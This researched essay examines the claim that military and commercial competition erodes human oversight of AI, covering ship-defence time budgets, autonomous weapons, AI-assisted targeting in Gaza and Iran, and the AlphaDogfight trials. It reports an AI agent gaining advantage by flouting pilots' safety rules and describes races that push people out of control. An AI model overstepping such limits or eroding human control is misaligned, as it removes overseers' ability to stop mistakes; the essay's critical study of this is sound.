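# Military speed pressure and the claim that competition erodes human oversight of AI

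## The military argument and the wider claim it is used to support

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, in time for it to matter. Military writers have argued since the 2010s that people will lose this ability in war. They reason that computers react faster than people, so a force that waits for a human decision will lose to one that does not. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", where combat moves too fast for human decisions, and American writers use the word "hyperwar" for a similar idea. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes both. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

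Other writers make much the same claim about companies competing to build and sell AI, and governments that want their country to have the strongest AI first. If they are right, a law or company policy that requires a human check will not last, because whoever obeys it falls behind.

### The military argument, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines make decisions faster than people do.
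2. In combat, the side that decides faster tends to win.
3. Waiting for a person's approval costs time.
4. At least one rival will stop waiting.
5. So every force that does not want to lose must stop waiting too.

Few people dispute the first premise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites a set of virtual dogfights in 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human pilot 5–0.

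The second premise is harder to pin down because it has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the faster side wins when both sides' decisions are equally good. In the strong version, it wins even when its decisions are worse. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised the strong version in 2016, when he asked how the United States should respond if rival machines could decide faster, "even if they're bad". Only the strong version gives a commander reason to remove a person whose judgement improves the decision. Scharre, who quotes Work, thinks that people and machines together make the best decisions, at least given the AI of 2021. Much of the support for the second premise comes from the OODA loop, the fighter pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

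*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), by Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, gives the fullest account of premise 3. They expect small human delays to compound, because the situation has moved on by the time an officer approves a recommendation, and each later decision starts from staler information. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* therefore describes a human review step as potentially "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". But the premise is about approving actions one at a time. Commanders can also use pre-authorisation, deciding before the fight which actions a machine may take alone and within what limits, which takes no time during the fight.

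Premise 4 rests mostly on what officers say about their adversaries. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, told Schogol, a reporter at *Task & Purpose*, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, while the US military does not. His example was a weapon with an AI sensor that detects movement and fires automatically. A landmine does something similar, so the example is weak evidence that anyone is automating commanders' decisions. But the argument can still hold if the premise is false, because each side has a reason to automate first if it believes the other will. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Scharre describes a recent version in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), in which drone swarms overwhelm the defenders'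 ability to respond, the defenders use more autonomy themselves, and eventually people cannot supervise everything the machines do and have to trust them.

The "must" in the conclusion could be a forecast or advice, and one can believe that competition pushes people out of decisions without believing that a military should let it. Hill and Gerras call weapons that kill without human intervention "probably inevitable" and want the military to plan for them, though they say they take no pleasure in it. Scharre accepts most of the same premises but calls the outcome a trap, because every state could end up with faster wars, less control over them and no advantage. He wants states to keep effective control of their forces and encourage rivals to do the same.

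### The wider claim

For companies, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems do many kinds of work faster and more cheaply than employees.
2. Companies that work faster and more cheaply take business from the rest.
3. Human checks, and tests before release, cost time and money.
4. At least one competitor will cut them.
5. So every company that wants to survive must cut them too.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms. They also quote an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later". His reasoning holds only for mistakes that can be fixed later, which include many software faults but not a missile strike on the wrong building.

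For states that race to build AI, the steps are these.

1. Developers can build powerful AI sooner if they test less and hand more of the research to AI.
2. The state that has the most powerful AI first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Careful testing and human supervision delay the work.
4. At least one rival state will not accept the delay.
5. So no state can afford to accept it.

There is some historical support for the second step. Scharre points out that between 1830 and 1890 national product per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by 7 percent in Russia. That gap took sixty years to open, however, so it is weak evidence about how much a three-month delay for tests would matter. Someone who thinks the months do matter also needs to assume that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could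 happen: ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, might do decades of research in a few months.

They also use a small calculation to show how a government could talk itself into the conclusion. Suppose leaders believe that a military AI project carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and that holding back means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If the project removed all risk of defeat, leaders who minimised expected harm would go ahead whenever they thought defeat was more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). People who see a war as a fight for existence easily consider defeat at least that bad. Leaders who think they could tolerate losing would hold back, given the same odds.

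"Faster" means something different in each of the three lists. In combat, it means fewer seconds between seeing a threat and acting on it. For a company that uses AI, it mostly means getting more work done for the money, and for a state that builds AI, it mostly means having a system ready sooner. Having a person approve every shot slows the response in combat but has no effect on when a state's system is ready.

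### What counts as oversight

The definition of oversight at the start requires more than a person's presence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. An overseer, it adds, needs both the understanding to see when to step in and the control to do it. The paper applies this to urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, and to slow ones in medicine or the courts. The crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had the control but lacked the understanding when the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre writes that people were in the loop both times, but that the automation contributed to their not understanding what the system was doing.

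Military and civilian writers describe the person's position with three phrases:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each action, and without approval nothing happens.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Out of the loop:** the system acts with neither approval nor supervision.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop and a person on the loop differ in kind. The person in the loop is a necessary part of the process that produces the result, while the person on the loop stands outside that process and corrects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop approval of each action as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop supervision preserves speed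 but depends on the supervisor staying alert, and alertness fades.

Another weakness of the phrases, as the military ethics guide *Principles into Practice* points out, is that people who use them often don't specify which loop they mean. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in the morning is in the loop for the list but may have no part in the decision to carry out each strike that afternoon.

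The central requirement of US policy does not use the phrase "in the loop", although Hill and Gerras describe the policy as keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. In its 2023 summary of the governing directive, the US Department of Defense asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean less than approval of every shot. The directive also has a category for weapons with a human on the loop, the "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", which Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted in the directive's first version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so that the rules keep up with AI.

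### Three pressures on oversight

Writers who say that competition erodes oversight usually have one of three pressures in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

A **response deadline** is the moment after which a response no longer works. An airbag must fill before the driver's head reaches the steering wheel, which leaves a few hundredths of a second, so carmakers don't design it to wait for the driver's permission. A missile close to a ship sets the same kind of deadline, and militaries already automate the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles against such attacks. In both cases, physics makes the time short, whatever any organisation decides. Time scarcity is inherent when it has outside causes like this, and induced when an organisation sets the pace itself.

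The **review load** is the number of machine outputs a person must check in a given time. Hill and Gerras illustrate it with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their clothes and mouths. Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope similarly, by bundling many small decisions into one approval, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission.

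The chocolate factory scene illustrates a review workload well, and for that reason it supports the military argument less than Hill and Gerras suppose. The chocolates have no deadline, and the belt speeds up because a supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders it to go faster. In war the enemy sometimes sets the pace, but Hill and Gerras's main real case is more like the factory. Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer spoke of another 36,000 targets waiting, and another user said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person could review all 36,000 in 200 hours. At ten minutes per target, the review would take 6,000 hours, or 25 eight-hour days for thirty reviewers. Some targets move, so a slower review would have lost some of them. Still, an army can relieve this pressure by adding reviewers or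 shortening the list, and neither would help a ship's crew with a missile seconds away.

A review load can arise without an enemy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes office workers and programmers whose AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) repeatedly request permission to continue. The users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

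The third pressure is to **field a system before testing is done**. Fielding speed is how fast a new system goes from development through testing into use. Ford gave itself 25 months to design and manufacture the Pinto, a small car meant to hold off foreign competition, and delivered it early with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Drivers had full control of their Pintos, but that control did not protect them because they did not know about the tank. Early release damages oversight by putting people in charge of a machine with faults that nobody has found yet or that nobody has told them about.

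Scharre distinguishes this pressure from the speed of battle. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The developers were not facing an imminent attack, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

### How the 2023 overview joins the races

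Hendrycks and colleagues discuss all of this under one heading, "AI Race". They cover the military race first and the corporate race second, then recast both as cases of evolutionary pressure. Their selection argument is that competition spreads the AI systems and organisations with the least human oversight, whatever anyone intends.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe military and corporate races as having the same structure, in which each competitor does what is sensible for itself and the result is worse for everyone. In their account, a cautious company or army loses ground to a reckless one, so even those who would rather go slowly speed up. As more machines take part, events move faster and become harder for people to follow, which makes handing over still more control look reasonable. They illustrate this with two scenarios, one about armies whose automated systems retaliate against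 a false alarm and one about an economy that has become too fast for its owners to follow.

Scharre draws the comparison in the other direction, from markets to war. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned of a "flash war" like the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. He also noted that a battlefield has no equivalent of the regulator who can halt trading.

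The 2023 overview groups different kinds of cases under one heading. Its military chapter is mainly about response deadlines. Its corporate disasters are the Pinto, two Boeing crashes that followed inadequate testing and pilot training, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, where the plant's owner had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. The Pinto and the Boeing aircraft were released early, while Bhopal was a case of saving money and had little to do with speed. Poor safety work is also not proof of pressure from a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as disasters that happened when competitive pressure was low.

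They also propose the same remedies for the different races: safety regulation, international agreements, AI for cyber defence, public control of the most general systems, and human oversight of important decisions. But the races are said to destroy human oversight, so it can work as a remedy only if something else relieves the pressure, and they do ask competitors to coordinate on keeping it. Even then, requiring six more months of tests would not change a missile's flight time, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not help a programmer with four hundred approval requests to review. It remains unclear whether a response deadline, an excessive review load and a rush to field untested systems have the same cause, and whether the same remedy would relieve all three.

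## How short response times remove human approval in battle

The military argument is strongest for a warship under missile attack, because the time to respond depends on the curve of the Earth and the speed of the missile, and the captain cannot extend it. Some anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the waves, so the Earth's curve hides them from the ship's radar for most of their flight. The crew's time to respond starts when the missile crosses the radar horizon, the greatest distance at which the radar can detect something at that height.

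### A time budget for ship defence

Suppose the radar stands 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres. From a height *h*, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by setting *R* to about 8,500 km, a third more than the real radius. The horizon is then 18.4 km from the radar and 9.2 km from the missile, so the radar can first detect the missile at about 28 km.

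At 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 28 seconds. At 300 metres per second, a little slower than sound, it takes 92 seconds. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and its computers need 6 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, and an interceptor has to leave the ship at least 10 seconds before impact to destroy the missile at a safe distance. These numbers are illustrative, but any real crew has to subtract similar amounts.

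| | Missile at 1,000 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from the radar horizon | 28 s | 92 s |
| Detection and tracking | −6 s | −6 s |
| Latest launch of the interceptor | −10 s | −10 s |
| Time left to decide | 12 s | 76 s |
| Time per missile, if eight arrive together | 1.5 s | 9.5 s |

The last row assumes that one officer approves each shot in turn, which leaves a second and a half for each, about long enough to press a button. The officer could instead approve all eight at once and take the full 12 seconds, but would struggle to find out in that time whether the contacts were real. A person might still manage against the slower missiles.

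This deadline depends partly on what the navy has bought. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 km away, giving the crew nearly four minutes to respond to the fast version. But no navy can keep a radar aircraft above every ship all the time, so ships need a defence that works in seconds.

### Phalanx and Aegis

Long before the current interest in AI, navies dealt with this problem by authorising weapons to fire in advance. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for close defence, since 1980. The gun is effective at about 1.5 km, a distance that a missile flying at 1 km per second covers in a second and a half. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for contacts, uses their speed and course to classify them as threats or not, and fires without further human approval. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch that mode on.

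Aegis, a larger system, connects a ship's radar to missiles with a much longer range. Its crew writes rules in advance about which contacts count as threats, based on features such as speed, height, distance and direction. Each rule can alert the crew, prepare a shot for their approval, or fire automatically. A person can still stop the firing, which puts that person "on the loop". But someone with a second and a half per missile can't judge individual shots, though they can shut down a system that is plainly malfunctioning.

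The Phalanx has failed both on standby and in automatic mode. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. A few rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Pre-authorisation suits ship defence because the rule is easy to write. Little other than a missile flies toward a warship at 300 metres per second, five metres above the sea. A rule for recognising a fighter in a crowded city would need more exceptions than anyone could list in advance. The attack on *Stark* also did far more harm than the stray rounds that hit *Missouri*. A navy can accept a few stray rounds to avoid losing a ship, but it could not accept a similar error rate from a system that chose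 which houses to bomb.

### How one side's automation shortens the other's deadline

The quick feedback that military writers fear comes from weapons that can destroy the other side's weapons before they fire, which leaves the other side less time to decide. A faster defensive gun doesn't shorten the attacker's decision time, though over several years it may lead the attacker to buy faster missiles or fire more of them at once.

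Suppose two hostile ships, A and B, detect each other at the same moment. Each has missiles that take 28 seconds to reach the other, and a ship that has been hit can no longer fire. Each ship must therefore fire no later than 28 seconds after its rival decides to fire.

1. Both captains take 60 seconds to decide. Each has a deadline of 88 seconds, with 28 to spare.
2. A's navy lets a computer fire after 2 seconds. Its missile arrives at 30 seconds, so B's deadline falls from 88 seconds to 30. B's captain, who still needs 60, never fires.
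3. B's navy installs a similar computer, and A's deadline also falls to 30 seconds.
4. A's navy regrets the change but can't give the decision back to a captain who needs 60 seconds.

Neither ship gains an advantage, and both navies lose the minute in which a captain might have noticed that the other ship was a ferry. But the deadline can't drop below the missile's 28-second flight time, however fast the rival's computer is, so a captain who could decide in 20 seconds would keep the decision. The captain would lose it if faster missiles or a shorter distance between the ships cut the flight time below 20 seconds.

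This is the security dilemma applied to speed. The political scientist Robert Jervis defined the dilemma in 1978, and Charles Glaser later pointed out that the harm comes from how a rival reacts to being less secure, not from the insecurity itself, which may deter an attack. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany pursued gas partly because it feared French work on it, and gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

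Robert Work asked about rivals who "go to Terminators" that decide badly but quickly, which is step 2 as B's navy would see it. B's captain may judge far better than A's computer, but in the duel a good decision at 60 seconds comes too late for a ship hit at 30. If the first hit did little damage, or A's computer often wasted its missiles on decoys, B could still win by deciding better. Work's question therefore doesn't establish the general claim, often assumed by people who cite the OODA loop, that speed beats judgement.

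Scharre calls the process a competition in speed and compares it with predators and prey that evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other. He thinks the battlefield "singularity" and "hyperwar" could follow if machine control spread from the close defence of ships and bases to much of the war. Political leaders would then be unable to give orders as fast as their own forces acted, and might find it hard to limit or end the war.

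The duel gives some reason to take this seriously for exchanges of fire, but less for a war as a whole. A fleet takes days to cross an ocean, and an army needs weeks to move its fuel and ammunition, however fast its computers are. People would have time for those decisions even if the shooting that followed was too fast for them. A weapon can also act without people when there is no hurry, and a sea mine, for example, may wait for months. In GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk on arms races and deterrence, the political scientist Michael Horowitz treats greater speed and reduced human control as two separate characteristics of autonomous weapons.

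### Inherent and induced time scarcity

Even when a decision formally remains with a person, they can lack the time to make it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) studies decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the choice to a person. Its example of inherent time scarcity is a nuclear attack, in which a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Its example of induced time scarcity is a targeting office where superiors expect people to keep up with the machine.

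In the nuclear case, supporters of AI hope that it will give leaders more time, because a computer can read satellite and radar data faster than analysts can. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it will. Leaders can't tell from a system's average accuracy whether the warning in front of them is correct. AI systems sometimes make mistakes that no person would make, and it is often hard to find out why they reached a conclusion. Leaders would have to check the warning before acting on it, which could use up the minutes the computer had saved.

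A rough calculation supports this worry. Suppose a missile warning system assesses its data once a minute and raises a false alarm only once in a million assessments. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system would produce a false alarm about every two years. No state has fired nuclear missiles at another, so any alarm would probably be false. Leaders would need to check it even though the system's assessments were almost always right.

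The 30-minute limit is also less strict for some states than for others. A state whose only nuclear missiles are in silos might lose them if it waited, but one with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after the attack. That gives the leaders of a state with submarines a reason to wait that the captain of ship B does not have.

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced scarcity with Israeli targeting in Gaza, citing reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Sources in the Israeli military's targeting division said that automation had raised its output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", about 730 times as many. One anonymous source compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to examine a target in depth, and complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One user of Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make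 sure it was a man.

These numbers describe different systems, so multiplying them would not show how long staff spent on a day's targets. The figure of 100 a day comes from 2023 reporting on Habsora, or "the Gospel", which mainly proposes buildings, and the 20 seconds comes from 2024 reporting on Lavender, which marks people. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, but they specifically describe pressure from superiors.

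Amoroso and colleagues explain why a hurried reviewer tends to approve. People often defer to a computer's recommendation even when they could find evidence against it, because looking for that evidence takes effort. This tendency is known as automation bias. Reviewers also have a career incentive to approve, since they take the blame personally if they wrongly override the machine but can blame the machine if they approve a bad recommendation. A reviewer with ten minutes per target would still have that incentive, so more time alone might not produce many more rejections.

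One proposed remedy is to build systems that deliberately slow people down before high-stakes decisions. That could work in a targeting office, but on a ship with 12 seconds left before a missile hits, it would reduce the crew's chance of stopping the missile. Commanders who dislike the remedy have an obvious interest in describing time pressure imposed by the chain of command as inherent to the situation. One test is whether people would have more time if their own superiors told them to slow down. The targeting staff would, but the ship's crew would not.

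The duel between ships A and B involves both kinds of scarcity. Time is inherently scarce for each navy acting alone, since B's navy, for example, can't change A's computer. But the scarcity is induced when the two navies are considered together, because they jointly created the 30-second deadline and could jointly undo it.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to carry out the attack. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that such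 software cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes.

Pentagon officials presented the speed as an achievement. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and shortened the time that targeting takes. The Arms Control Association says these strikes took place over 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. The pace was higher at the start. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration of 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

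Each target may have received more than three minutes of attention, because many teams can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of the list years earlier. The totals show that the review load was heavy, but they don't measure how well people reviewed the targets. Congress may not know that either. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, replied "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it" when asked whether a person always approved strikes.

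On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make. Oliverio (2026) reported the hearing for *Military Times* in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The notice for what appears to be the same hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. It lists no Pentagon officials or serving commanders, so the testimony is better evidence of what critics fear than of what happened in command centres. In June, Human Rights Watch had already called for militaries to keep the speed and scale of AI systems within what their users can mentally handle, in *Addressing Artificial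 Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that the strike killed at least 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military investigation pointed to US responsibility. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by mid-October, when Pentagon officials reportedly planned to withhold their report until after the November elections.

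The best-supported part of the explanation is an old error in the records. The military had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises *Los Angeles Times* reporting, says an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note was in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, and the people who planned the strike never saw it.

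AI's role is less clear. In March, US officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and a common human error was more likely. Sources gave Semafor much the same account a week later. By September, investigators were reportedly blaming overreliance on AI as well as bad intelligence and old images. According to a US press report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

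These accounts are compatible, because people left an outdated entry in a database and other people later trusted software to catch it. Reports differ more on whether AI chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times wrote that Claude only helps to identify points of interest and doesn't directly create targets. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, and none of these accounts establishes how long anyone looked at the target.

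The published facts about Minab are a poor fit for the claim, often made by critics of military AI, that machines acted too fast for people to keep up. The analyst's note was seven years old, and commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A commander may have good reasons to hit mobile missile launchers in the first hours of a war, before their crews can move them, but those reasons don't apply to a fixed site such as a school. More seconds at the approval screen might not have helped either. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared old images with new ones. Like the Patriot crews in 2003, they may have had the power to stop the attack but not understood enough to know that they should.

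### Five conditions

The duel between the two ships meets all five conditions below. Together, these conditions put a military at a disadvantage if it keeps human approval and make approval hard to restore later. Judging by the published accounts, the strikes in Gaza and the strike on Minab meet few of them.

1. **Something outside the organisation sets the deadline.** The flight time of an enemy missile qualifies, and a superior's demand for more targets does not.
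2. **Lateness brings a large, irreversible loss.** A sunk ship stays sunk, whereas an air force that postpones a strike on a warehouse can usually carry it out the next day. Killing the wrong people is irreversible too, so an argument for firing quickly also has to show that the danger from waiting exceeds the danger from a mistake.
3. **A rival's speed shortens one's own deadline.** Where it doesn't, a navy can automate its close defence and the pressure may stop there. The sources in Gaza described pressure from their superiors, and none of it depended on Hamas choosing targets faster.
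4. **Removing the person really saves the time.** If an aircraft needs an hour to reach its target, cutting a 30-second approval shortens the attack by less than 1 percent. In nuclear warning, leaders may need the saved minutes to check the machine.
5. **Nobody can slow both sides.** No authority can halt two navies in a battle as a regulator halts trading, though the navies can make agreements beforehand. If A and B kept twice as far apart, their missiles would need 56 seconds instead of 28, and a captain who could decide in 50 would have time to do so even against a rival's computer.

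## Whether the faster decision cycle wins, in air combat and outside it

Ship A wins its duel because its missile hits Ship B before B's captain has finished deciding. Writers who extend that result to war as a whole, and to business, usually rely on John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), though Boyd cared less about speed than many who cite him. According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, the loop underpins the Pentagon's plans for linking sensors and commanders across all its services. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, predicts that differences in decision-making ability and speed "will prove to be decisive", but her essay contains no measurements.

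### What Boyd meant

Boyd flew at the very end of the Korean War and then spent six years teaching and studying air tactics. He had a standing bet of $40 that he could get behind any challenger within 40 seconds and never lost it, according to Grant Hammond, who edited his briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018).

The briefings start with aircraft design. Boyd wanted a fighter that could lose and gain energy (speed and height) faster than its opponent while also turning more tightly. A pilot with an attacker behind him could then slow and turn so abruptly that the attacker overshot. Boyd called these quick changes "fast transients". A high top speed does little to make them possible. One of his examples was the American F-86, which did well against the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea although the MiG climbed faster. The F-86 had hydraulic controls, which let its pilot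 change quickly from one manoeuvre to another, and a bubble canopy, which gave him a better view.

Boyd then generalised from aircraft to pilots, and later to armies. To win, he argued, one should work at a faster tempo than the opponent or, better still, get inside the opponent's cycle. That means changing the situation after the opponent has observed it but before the opponent's response takes effect. In a dogfight it might go like this:

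1. The pilot in front turns left, and the pilot behind starts to follow.
2. Before the second aircraft has come round, the first reverses to the right.
3. The pilot behind is now turning the wrong way and needs a moment to notice.
4. By the time he corrects, the first aircraft has moved again, so his correction is wrong too.

After a few decision cycles, the slower pilot is responding to positions the other aircraft left seconds ago. Boyd wanted to cause this confusion, and speed was one way to do it. His slides also recommend distorting what the opponent observes, and even a slow deception can confuse an enemy.

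Boyd called orientation, the picture of the world that people form from their culture, their experience and what is happening around them, "the most important part of the OODA loop". It affects what they look for and which options occur to them, so someone who speeds up with a badly wrong picture will mostly make mistakes faster. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on Boyd's ideas, uses the term "incestuous amplification" for the way people's beliefs can distort what they observe, and gives targeting decisions in drone warfare as an example. A faster cycle would not have corrected the outdated records behind the Minab strike either.

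Boyd also distrusted technical remedies for command failures. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), a new edition of one of his briefings, he lists failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and complains that the military responded with more sensors, computers and display devices. He preferred to have officers train together until they understood one another and their commander's intentions, so that they could act without asking. Supporters of autonomous weapons could cite this approach, since both remove the wait for approval, but Boyd was delegating to people who shared their commander's picture of the situation, and he warned that speed without that harmony would confuse one's own side.

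INFORMS (2010) notes that people often reduce Boyd's work to the claim that "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Boyd was partly responsible for this. According to *Influence strategies*, he used the term for almost two decades before first defining it on paper, in a briefing he finished in January 1996. The familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle is not his, but some of his slides do praise plain speed, including one that quotes a German general's principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage".

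### From simulated dogfights to live ones

The best-known evidence for the popular reading is the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, the source of the 5–0 score that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams train AI agents to fly a simulated F-16. The winning agent, built by a small company called Heron Systems, had practised in about four billion simulations. It then faced a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, whom the organisers identified only by his call sign, Banger. He flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five rounds, each of which started from a head-on pass, as The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) recounts.

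Banger's explanation supports the case for speed. He said he had to notice each change, rethink his plan, decide, and then move the stick, while the agent adjusted almost at once.

The agent had advantages besides fast decisions, however. The simulator gave it exact data on both aircraft, so it never had to look for its opponent or guess how fast he was flying. In Breaking Defense (2020), a pilot argued that observing and orienting are the heart of dogfighting, and that the simulation had done both for the machine. To score a hit, the agent only had to point its nose at the other aircraft within 3,000 feet, without pulling a trigger. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take shots from nearly head-on, and the agent routinely did both. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* points out that the scenario also had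 no missiles, radar, wingmen or worries about fuel. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), DARPA's commentator, Justin Mock, credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability".

A rough calculation suggests that in a head-on shot, permission to risk a collision helped the agent about as much as faster reflexes did. If the aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, they take 1.4 seconds to go from 3,000 feet apart to 500. A person who takes a quarter of a second to react loses about a sixth of that time. An agent that ignores the 500-foot rule gains nearly 0.3 seconds to shoot. DARPA could have isolated the effect of speed by making the agent wait as long as a human before each move, but the published accounts describe no such match.

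Live tests have since resolved some of the objections. DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board. In December 2022 the agents flew it against simulated opponents, and DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator. In September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other nose to nose, according to DefenseScoop (2024). AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights and that the Air Force did not disclose who won.

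Copp (2024) wrote in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that some versions of the AI were beating human pilots by May 2024, but gave no scores. After riding in the X-62A during a mock dogfight, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, told Copp that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters as routine.

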